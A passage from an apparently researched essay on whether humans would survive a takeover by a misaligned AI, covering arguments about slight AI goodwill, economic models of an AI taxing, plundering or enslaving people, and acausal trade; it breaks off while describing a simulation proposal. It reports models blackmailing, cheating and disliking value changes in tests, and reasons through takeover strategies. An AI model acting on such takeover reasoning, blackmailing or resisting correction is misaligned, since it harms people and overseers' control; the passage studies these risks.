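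Levin's argument is more convincing for an AI that is only just strong enough to win. A much stronger one could disarm and guard people who resisted it, so it could win without exterminating them. Levin doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options so carefully, since current models that defy people often seem to have lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. If future AIs behave like this, comparing their chances of success with and without killing will be a poor guide to what they do.

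An AI might also need people's help. Human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population, and the people who seize power generally need the rest to keep working. An AI would need human workers too if robots could not yet run its power plants and factories. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could then extend its power by paying people or influencing their leaders. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help it keep human allies for a transitional period.

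This protection would last only until machines could do the work. People would be in the most danger if the AI no longer needed them while they could still threaten its hold on power. If it became secure before it stopped needing them, it would have little reason to kill them as a precaution.

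## Survival because the AI cares a little about people

Once an AI had secured its power, people would pose little threat to it, and keeping them alive would take a tiny share of its resources. But it would still need a reason to do so. The most direct reason is goodwill, meaning that the AI cares, however slightly, about people getting what they want.

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares argued that humans happened to inherit their concern for all kinds of minds, and that a mind with a different origin need not share it. Paul Christiano accepted this, but in the comments he objected to what he took to be a further suggestion, that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

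### Christiano's case for a trillionth

Christiano measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth. People care a little about whether actual cows get what cows want, and if they kill cows, they do it to achieve something else. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, and he saw no argument that justified so much confidence.

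At Ord's rate of loss, an AI willing to give up a trillionth of everything it could reach would accept a delay of less than two days for people's sake, while one willing to give up a billionth would accept five years. Christiano made a similar distinction. With a trillionth, he thought the AI might only store people's brains, but with a billionth he didn't think anyone had to die.

Part of his argument is that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose each preference has an independent 1% chance of involving some concern for weak creatures. A mind with 10 preferences then has about a 10% chance of having at least one such preference, and a mind with 300 has about a 95% chance. These chances are lower if the preferences have common causes. Training would probably not remove a small preference of this kind, because the preference would hardly affect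 how well the AI did its tasks.

Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to many accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived mostly among allies, and used empathy to predict one another, and they weren't clever enough to keep exact track of kin and debts. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky gave evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from this list. If ten separate factors each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have some such factors too, though perhaps different ones. AIs learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and their developers reward them for treating people well. He could accept that the chance of AIs being kind was 50% or somewhat lower, but not that it was close to zero.

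He did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. A smart AI might notice every case in which kindness lowered its score, and further training could then remove it. Christiano replied that this would happen only if kindness is a disadvantage in training. He agreed that enough training on tasks that penalized kindness would eventually remove it.

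Another commenter questioned whether humans are a reassuring example. Humanity may spend more than a millionth of its resources on animal welfare, but it spends far more on producing meat, milk and eggs in ways that animals would hate. An AI could treat people similarly if it had a little goodwill toward them and a much stronger desire that conflicted with it. Christiano had set this case aside, accepting that an AI might have strong preferences incompatible with human survival. He was arguing only against the idea that AIs would kill people out of near-total indifference.

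### Soares's reply

Soares agreed that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would do it that way. He called this concern for people's preferences "pseudokindness", because he thought the word "kindness" had too many unwanted connotations, and argued that it could take many forms, most of them bad for humans. For example, an AI might grant every wish within some budget, so that only the most careful people avoided ruining themselves. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

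He also doubted that humans were pseudokind. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would want to teach them the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted. If he is right, humanity is not an example of the property that Christiano hoped to find in AIs.

Christiano thought that if most people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else, and that they wouldn't need deep philosophy to learn that the creatures didn't want to be murdered. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Another commenter asked why a helper who was worried about this wouldn't leave the creatures alone.

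Soares's argument gives more reason to doubt that people would live well than to think they would die. Most of his examples involve an AI that ruins people's lives or gradually changes them, and few involve one that kills everybody. He partly accepted this during the exchange. He said he was moving somewhat towards the view that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in a direction it preferred, though he had not decided how far to move.

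Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, also suggested that an AI might start out caring about existing people but stop after thinking about it for long enough. He expected that, on reflection, he would not give creatures that happened to be alive in 2022 special weight over others that could exist instead. He compared this to the way people stopped worrying about what the gods wanted because they came to think that the idea of a god did not describe anything real, not because they became crueller. He thought an AI might come to see "the preferences of existing weak agents" in the same way.

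Greenblatt replied that most humans, after reflection, would probably still want to preserve people who wished to go on living. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid a process of reflection if it could see that the result would be horrifying. This argument is good if the AI can predict where its thinking will lead, but less reassuring if its values change through many small revisions that each seem harmless.

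### What the AI would care about

Christiano's argument requires an AI that cares about the particular people who exist and what they want. An AI could instead care about something associated with people, such as conversation, human faces or minds that resemble ours, and living people might not be the best source of it.

Soares compared people to horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Horses stopped being economically useful, but many are still around because some people enjoy having them. He agreed that an AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them, provided it enjoyed them more than the "puppets" it could build out of the same matter. But people's fondness for horses in general doesn't guarantee that any particular horse gets what it wants. People breed horses to suit themselves, and an AI could change people far more than that to suit itself.

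An AI that cares slightly about people also wouldn't necessarily use even a small share of its resources to keep them alive. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on takeover deaths pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but still choose an extra galaxy over keeping people alive.

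We can see the difference by counting in stars. Suppose that keeping everyone alive delays the AI's expansion by a month. At Ord's rate, this loses it about 17 trillionths of the reachable universe, or some 17 billion of its 10²¹ stars. That is about two stars for each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. If the AI values every star equally and values each survivor as much as w stars, it spares people if

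8.2 billion × w > 17 billion,

so w must be a little over 2. An AI that valued each person as much as three stars would save everyone. An AI that valued each person as much as one whole star would let everyone die, although it would be odd to call it indifferent.

Whether such an AI saves people depends on the size of the universe. If the same region contained ten times as many stars, the delay would lose the AI 170 billion of them, and an AI that valued each person at three stars would now let people die. It would care about them as much as before, but saving them would mean giving up more stars. An AI that was willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had would save people in both cases, because the delay would still lose it only 17 trillionths of the stars.

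The difference between the two kinds of caring shrinks if each additional star is worth less to the AI than the last. Suppose its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of stars it has, so that every doubling is worth the same to it. Losing 17 trillionths of its stars would then matter equally little however many it had, and even a very small fixed value on each survivor would be enough to outweigh the loss. Much therefore depends on whether the AI's other desires ever come close to being satisfied.

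Suppose an AI ranks only final arrangements of matter and likes those that contain people. It gives the resources that support one living person a score of 1 if they keep supporting that person, and 1.001 if they support a redesigned human-like being instead. It would then replace everyone. If it liked people a million times more, both scores would be a million times higher and it would make the same choice. It might fill galaxies with human-like beings while killing everybody now alive. People would be safe from this AI only if they were the best thing it could make, and Soares thinks they probably wouldn't be.

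Greenblatt agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not protect people. He used slight caring to mean that an AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when it had to choose. He thinks this motive is natural because humans often have it. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

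Yudkowsky and Soares gave a fuller answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. They distinguish an AI with some humanlike values from one that has all human values at a low weight and acts on them once its other wants are met. If an AI did pick up a weak preference for "free people getting what they want", as one preference among billions, they expect that the others would distort it, much as people who want to conserve nature might still edit out its most agonising parasites. The AI might also interpret the words in a way we would hate. For instance, it could count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

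These examples show that an AI could care about people in many bad ways, but not how likely each one is. If an AI learned from human writing what people want, their desire to stay alive would be among the easiest things to learn. A preference for human freedom might be much easier to distort.

### Whether AIs learn human motives from human text

The disagreement depends partly on where an AI's motives come from. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced humans who enjoy ice cream. They expect AIs' drives to be just as hard to predict from what their developers rewarded. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject the comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). All three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and are answering critics who say its work will destroy the world.

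Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. AI developers use gradient descent, a procedure that can directly adjust all the numbers inside a network, and does so repeatedly to improve the network's answers. They think gradient descent is more like the way a person learns. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

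Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by current models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and antisemitism, as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things. If the models learned their faults from people, they may also have learned some human kindness.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be equally suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since the cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone. This analogy assumes some of what is in dispute. We trust the colleague partly because we know from long experience that people rarely poison cookies, and we have no such experience of superintelligences.

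Human-like motives could also be dangerous. A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a single superintelligent human would pose a high risk of disaster, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's and would probably be selfish. A commenter on the exchange between Christiano and Soares pointed out that human kindness varies widely, from Gandhi to Hitler, and that people's concern for others often stops at the edge of their own group. An AI that learned kindness from our writing could also learn to exclude us from the group it cared about.

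The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of human writing, so it learns what honesty and harmlessness are before they try to make it honest or harmless. Evolution could not have aimed our motives at genetic fitness in this way, because our ancestors had no concept of it. A model can understand harmlessness without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks early understanding makes human concepts more likely to shape the model's goals. He also notes that models have so far misbehaved mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or staying in operation.

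Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that we would find current models' motives very strange if we understood them properly. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he thinks a strange AI could still follow instructions and refuse to seize power. That reason for hope no longer applies once an AI has taken over. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, slightly wrong values would probably produce a world with almost no value by human standards. But this is a claim about the future as a whole, and such a future might still include one planet inhabited by humans.

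### How current models value human lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

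They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their method, the score of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the higher-scoring outcome about 84% of the time.

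These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models contradicted themselves, by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x, in under 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

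To see how a model traded off lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people and a and b depend on the country. They could then work out how many lives from one country the model treated as equal to one life from another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people.

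The method can produce a ratio of ten to one from a weak preference. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, so the model is not very sensitive to the number of lives, and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. The curves then give a ratio of e^(0.23/0.1), or about ten to one. Yet if the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose a Japanese life over an American one only about 59% of the time. These values are made up, but they show why we cannot judge from the ratio alone how strongly a model favours one group. The models also could not answer that two options were equally good, although a model that chose at random would look indifferent on average.

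If a ruling AI valued lives according to this curve, it would care much more about having some survivors than about saving everyone. Raising the number of survivors from one to a thousand would give it about 30% of the value of raising it from one to 8 billion. It might therefore keep only a small population if saving everyone took noticeably more resources. The curve was not fitted to decisions about the fate of humanity, so it may not apply here.

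More encouragingly, Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave AIs power through physical force, although a few capable models were exceptions. But larger models also disliked the prospect of having their values changed, which could make it harder for people to correct an AI that valued them in the wrong way. The researchers stress that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

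They also found that the preferences of more capable models resembled one another, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. If this continues, the AIs in power might all have some goodwill toward people or all have none, so having more of them would not give people more independent chances of finding one that cared.

### How far training changes what a model cares about

*Teaching Claude why* attributes Claude's blackmail to Anthropic's earlier safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not taught the model how to behave when it acted on its own. In the unfamiliar test, the model seemed to treat its instructions as the beginning of a dramatic story and to act as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test about sabotaging research, it misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

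This supports the view that models get many of their motives from human writing. It also shows why those motives may not be kind. Human writing includes a lot of science fiction in which AIs threaten people, and a model can learn to play that part too.

Anthropic could change the role a model plays to some extent. It trained a model on stories about AIs that behaved well and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. The model's rate of blackmail in tests fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which it advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

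Training on the constitution did not completely replace the models' old character. The trained models described Claude's beliefs differently from what they called their own, and Anthropic still saw this gap in Claude Opus 4.5. The kind of training also mattered. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios that closely resembled the tests, the model misbehaved less in the tests but no less in separate audits. So training can give a model kinder habits that carry over to some new situations, but developers cannot yet count on this, especially in a takeover, which would be about as new a situation as a model could face.

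### What an AI's takeover would tell us about its goodwill

An AI that ruled the world would have options that no current test offers. In the questions about lives, a model chose between different numbers of people from different groups, but it could not choose to use the same resources to build something it liked better. A model that cared about living people could therefore give the same answers as one that cared only about human-like beings. Researchers could test Soares's worry more directly by adding the option to build something else, although a model might still choose differently once its choices had real consequences.

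The takeover would also be evidence about the AI's motives, because an AI that cared strongly about people would be less likely to seize power from them. Suppose that 90% of powerful AIs care strongly about people, and that 1% of these would take over if they could, compared with 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 AIs, 29 would take over, of which 9 care strongly about people. That is about 31%, compared with 90% of all the AIs.

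An AI that takes over could still care slightly about people. A wish to spend a trillionth of the universe on them would hardly discourage it from taking the rest, so AIs with that wish might be almost as common among those that took over as among those that didn't. Evidence that today's models have learned a little concern for people is therefore more useful for predicting how people would fare after a takeover than evidence that the models usually behave well. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the way people would need at roughly 50%, but this is a guess that no experiment has yet narrowed down.

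Even an AI with the right kind of goodwill might not pass it on to its successors. One commenter expects AIs to build new AIs that compete for resources, with those that use no resources on people growing slightly faster. Over many generations, a very small concern for people could disappear. An AI could avoid this by competing as hard as the others and acting on its goodwill only once it was secure. But people would need its protection during the competition, when the AIs' industry would be overheating the Earth.

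## Survival because people produce something the AI wants

An AI with no goodwill might still keep people alive if it gained more from their work than from robbing or replacing them. A dictator who cares nothing for his subjects has a similar reason to spare them, because he needs the taxes they pay.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical AI that puts no value on human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, so it can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step and works out what the AI would do.

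### From punishment to taxation

People are safest while they can still punish theft. An AI that wants zinc produced by people would prefer to steal it, but would rather pay than be punished for stealing. The threat of punishment works only if people would carry it out. Suppose that people lose 10 units of value from a theft. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would take 6 units, they will do it, so the AI will expect this and pay. If it would take 15, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal. A takeover ends this protection, because people can't punish an AI that holds effectively all the power.

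Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for people to punish but that equally strong rivals rule the neighbouring areas. People can't stop their local AI from robbing them, but they can move some of their zinc production to the area of a rival that takes less. The AI may then do better by taking a moderate amount each year so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It fails if the AIs collude, and an AI that could take all of people's zinc might also be able to stop them from leaving.

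Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson for the case closest to a complete takeover, in which a single AI rules everyone. Olson argued that a secure ruler benefits from its subjects' prosperity because it can keep taking a share. If the AI takes everything this year, people will have less reason, and perhaps less ability, to produce zinc next year.

Let S be the AI's gain from taking everything once, s the smaller amount it can take in each later year, and T the amount it could collect every year as a tax. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the AI's patience, so that it values a tonne of zinc next year as much as d tonnes now. Taxing people forever is worth

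T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d),

while plundering them is worth

S + ds / (1 − d).

Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good as plundering when

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, this becomes 90d ≥ 60, so d must be at least two thirds. At two thirds, both plans are worth 120. An AI with a d of 0.5 gets 110 from plunder and 80 from taxes, while one with a d of 0.9 gets 190 from plunder and 400 from taxes.

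This does not require much patience, since an AI could value next year's zinc a third less than this year's and still choose to tax. Thompson expects an AI to be far more patient than that, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But even a patient AI has reason to plunder if it may soon lose power. If it sees a 40% chance each year that a rival will take over its zinc supply, its effective d is at most 0.6, which is low enough for it to choose plunder over taxation.

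Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the short term, because such AIs would have less reason to seize power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would be more likely to plunder. He also suggests that a patient AI might commit to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted the limit would produce more.

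In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same zinc. It would steal any surplus it found. People could respond by producing only what they needed to live on, which would leave almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wanted more, it would have to pay in advance. If the zinc it could buy is worth 50 to it, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 40, it pays as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now. Thompson adapts this case from Peter Leeson's work on people who traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

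Thompson considers this the bleakest case, but by his payoffs people can do better in it than under a secure ruler, because a patient AI pays them instead of taxing them. They do better partly because he lets them choose how much to produce when the AI has only one chance to steal, but gives them no choices under a single ruler. He also assumes the AI can't force people to work. An AI with effectively all the power probably could, which would make a threat to stop producing much weaker.

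He concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, can't escape it, and face an AI that is impatient.

### If machines could do the work

Thompson's conclusion depends on people being the best use of the land and energy they occupy. In his model, an AI that plunders people gets only s in each later year. A real AI could clear the land and put machines on it. Let R be what those machines would yield each year after their upkeep. Plundering people and then replacing them is worth S + dR / (1 − d), so taxing them is at least as good only when

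d(S − R) ≥ S − T.

With S at 100 and T at 40 as before, the AI needs more patience to keep people as the machines improve.

| Yearly yield from machines (R) | Lowest patience (d) at which the AI taxes people |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

Once R is at least as large as T, the AI does better by plundering, however patient it is. It gets 100 instead of 40 in the first year, and at least as much as the tax would bring in every later year.

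Machines could be a better use of the land for the AI even if they produced no more than people do. If people produce 100 units a year and need 60 of them to live on, the AI can take at most 40 a year without starving them. If machines on the same land also produced 100 but needed only 50 for upkeep, the AI could take 50.

Building the machines would take resources, which could protect people for a while. Suppose the machines cost 500 to build and yield 60 a year. An AI with a d of 0.9 gets 400 from taxing people and 140 from replacing them, so it keeps them. A more patient AI, with a d of 0.99, gets 4,000 from taxes and 5,540 from replacement, so it replaces them. This is the opposite of Thompson's model, in which patience protects people.

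Replacing human work with AI is quickly getting cheaper, at least for work done on computers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a September 2026 estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate is less informative about mining zinc, for which an AI would also need robots.

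Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need anything from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but its industry might still harm them. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But they would have to offer something the AI wanted. It would not agree to leave the Earth its sunlight in exchange for zinc it had no use for.

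### Comparative advantage

Thompson argues that an AI would value human output because of comparative advantage, a principle that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Even if an AI were better than people at making zinc, its time might be better spent designing spacecraft, so it could gain by leaving the zinc to people.

Yudkowsky explains the principle with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

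| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, but Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes. It makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, while Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, and both countries save time.

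Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but points out that it assumes both countries' workers go on existing. Both countries do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but Freedonia might do better still by killing the Sylvanians and taking their land. Even with trade, Sylvania's workers might not earn enough to eat. Horses could still do some work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay, and some went to glue factories. Yudkowsky also notes that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

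The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates how much more an AI could gain by seizing people's resources than by trading with them. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI seizes the 10,000 joules the person would have used for the video, it can make 500 videos itself and gains a thousand times as much energy as it would save by trading.

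People could also starve without any theft if they had to outbid AIs for what they needed. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that adding huge numbers of AI workers would eventually lower wages, because land and energy are limited. In a standard model of production where land accounts for a fifth of output and technology stays the same, increasing both workers and equipment a thousandfold on the same land reduces wages to 1000^(−0.2), or about a quarter, of their original level. Better technology could offset this for a long time, but not forever if there are physical limits to how much it can improve. When wages fall below the cost of enough food to live on, human workers starve, but AIs can keep working as long as their work pays for their electricity.

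The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful about human jobs, but he accepts that AIs could push up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. In a passage quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, he expects most governments would step in to prevent this. After a takeover, no human government would be able to do so.

In the most reassuring economic model, from *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), people would still earn wages even if computers could do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power. Human work would still be worth paying for because it would save some computing power for other uses. Average wages would even be higher than before such AI existed, although nobody could earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. But the model assumes a competitive market, in which AIs pay people and don't rob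 them. Higher average wages are also no longer guaranteed if people and AIs have to compete for other limited resources, such as land and energy.

Restrepo also explains why AIs would not leave any essential kind of work entirely to people. The amount people could do would stay fixed while everything else grew, which would hold back the whole economy. People might keep jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality and live performance, but a paperclip-making AI would have no use for those services.

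### While AIs still need people

Human work could be worth a great deal to an AI just after a takeover and almost nothing later. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does up to 10¹⁸ calculations per second, that all the world's computers can do about 10²¹, and that computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. By these estimates, the brains of everyone alive could do several million times as many calculations as today's computers, but only about one part in 10²⁶ of the eventual total. The number of calculations is only a rough guide to what work is worth. Still, if a month's delay in spreading through space loses the AI 17 parts in a trillion, people's work in the long run could not come close to making up for that loss. They would have to be useful early on, for example by helping the AI expand sooner.

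Dependence on people might also make AIs more helpful to them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this as natural selection among families of AIs, in which the families that copy themselves fastest become the most common. Each copy either spends a share of its resources on helping people or puts everything into making more copies. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a fault may disable all the copies in a family at once. People then repair some of them, preferably those that have helped. Helping people therefore slows a family's growth in normal times but improves its chances of recovering from a failure.

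Suppose that people always recognise which copies have helped and that repair is the only reward they offer. Natural selection then favours families in which the share of copies that help people is

f = p/k − (1 − p)h,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here h is the AIs' ability to repair themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to repair them. If p is 0.02 and k is 0.10, 20% of copies help people when AIs can't repair themselves at all, and about 10% do when h is 0.1. None do once h reaches about 0.20. The AIs would still benefit from human repairs at that point, but no longer enough to make helping people worthwhile.

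People would also have to judge AIs well. With the same values of p and k, no copies help if people's judgements are right less than about 86% of the time, even when the AIs can't repair themselves at all. A growing AI population could weaken the incentive even if self-repair doesn't improve, because each AI would get less repair work if people can do only a fixed amount.

Lo and Zhao find that AIs that depend entirely on human repair can't drive humans extinct. As people became fewer, they would repair fewer AIs, and each new fault would shrink the AI population further, so the AIs would do people less harm. AIs that can repair themselves and grow fast enough without people have no such limit. In simulations of one such case, people secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. The runs differed only in when the faults happened.

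Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Even the result about full dependence would not protect everyone, since a population can fall very far without reaching zero. The AIs in the model also don't plan ahead. A superintelligence that knew it needed people could look after them only until it had built its own repair robots. That temporary care might still matter if people used the time to make an agreement that the AI had some other reason to keep.

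### Survival as livestock

Thompson thinks much the same reasoning would apply to an AI that enslaves people. A patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could take from them in the long run. He believes its self-interest would be "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", because it would avoid torture that reduced its slaves' output.

Being useful to the AI would not protect people from cruelty that increased their output. Farmers feed their hens and protect them from disease, but many also keep them in cages because this makes eggs cheaper. An AI could likewise profit from keeping people healthy while controlling where they lived, how long they worked and whether they had children, even if their lives were not worth living.

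The AI would have no reason to keep everyone alive. Suppose a worker produces 100 units of goods a year and needs 60 to live on, while a retired person needs the same 60 and produces nothing. The AI gains 40 units a year from the worker and loses 60 on the retired person. It might keep the retired person alive if grief or anger over the death would make the worker produce much less. It could also breed people who ate less, worked harder or didn't grieve.

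Thompson's condition for taxing people applies to them as a single group, so it doesn't determine how many would survive. An AI that kept people only for their output would keep an additional worker only if that worker produced more than they consumed and machines could not use the same resources better. If robots could do most jobs but a few still required people, the AI might let billions die but keep a few million, enough for humanity to avoid extinction.

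## Survival because someone else might reward the AI

An AI that cared nothing for people and had no use for their work could still have a reason to spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. After a takeover, nobody on Earth would have anything to offer, so the proposed sources of reward are elsewhere. They include alien civilisations, beings who might be simulating our world, and humans in other versions of history where AI turned out well. The AI could not negotiate with most of them, so the idea depends on an unusual kind of bargain in which the parties never communicate.

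### Bargaining without contact

Suppose two AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each must choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other AI does, each AI gets one more point by defecting. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice will cause, so it would defect.

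If the two AIs are exact copies in identical situations, they will make the same choice, so each will get 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. Logical decision theories recommend cooperating here, because on these theories an agent chooses as if it were also deciding what its copies do and what accurate predictors expect it to do. Cooperating can be better even if the other AI is not an exact copy. If the other AI makes the same choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m on average and defecting is worth 4(1 − m) + m, so cooperating is better when m is more than two thirds.

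Acausal trade applies this reasoning to parties who can't communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, an AI might rule the Earth while a human civilisation exists so far away that no signal could pass between them. The civilisation makes some paperclips because it predicts that the AI will spare people if it does, and the AI spares people because it predicts that the civilisation will make the paperclips. Both sides gain if the humans value the lives much more than the materials and the AI gets more paperclips from the deal than it could have made out of the Earth.

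### Why people could not make the deal themselves

In 2022, Soares argued that people who expected logical decision theory to make an AI merciful had misunderstood the theory. An AI that follows it cooperates when that gets it more of what it wants, and has no general fondness for others who reason the same way. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it defects, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the AI's.

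He made the same point with a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, you do better on average by taking only the closed box. But if the predictor fills the closed box regardless of what it expects you to do, you should take both.

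Soares thought a misaligned AI would have no reason to keep a promise to people who could not reliably tell whether it was honest. Suppose they hold a paperclip-making AI in a box, and it promises them half the universe if they let it out. They study its code and judge that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than they expect from the next AI, so they release it. But they would also have released a dishonest AI that looked the same to them. The AI's release therefore doesn't depend on its being honest, and it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking its promise.

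To give the AI a reason to be honest, people would have to read its mind well enough to release it only if it really would share. Soares thought that anyone who could do this could probably build an AI that wanted to help them. He thought that asking for less, even a single star, wouldn't solve the problem, because he expected a superintelligence to be able to study people until it was almost certain that their decision to release it had not depended on its intentions.

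People could instead try to reward the AI later from whatever it gave them. Suppose the AI gives them half the universe, and they use it to simulate the AI many times and reward it with 1% of the universe. The AI ends up with 51%, but it could have kept 100%. A reward can change the AI's decision only if it comes from resources the AI could not have taken for itself.

### The simulation proposal

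David Matolcsi's essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that the reward should come from humans who, unlike us, succeeded in aligning their AI. The underlying idea is that an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has reason to care what the simulators want, even if there are no simulators. Matolcsi traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on the SL4 message board in 2007, and Bostrom discussed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

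The plan begins in a world where humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims. Humanity then settles a large part of the universe and uses a small share of its resources to simulate many civilisations on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If computers couldn't run such simulations, humanity could set aside real planets where life would evolve and build AI while tiny robots watched.

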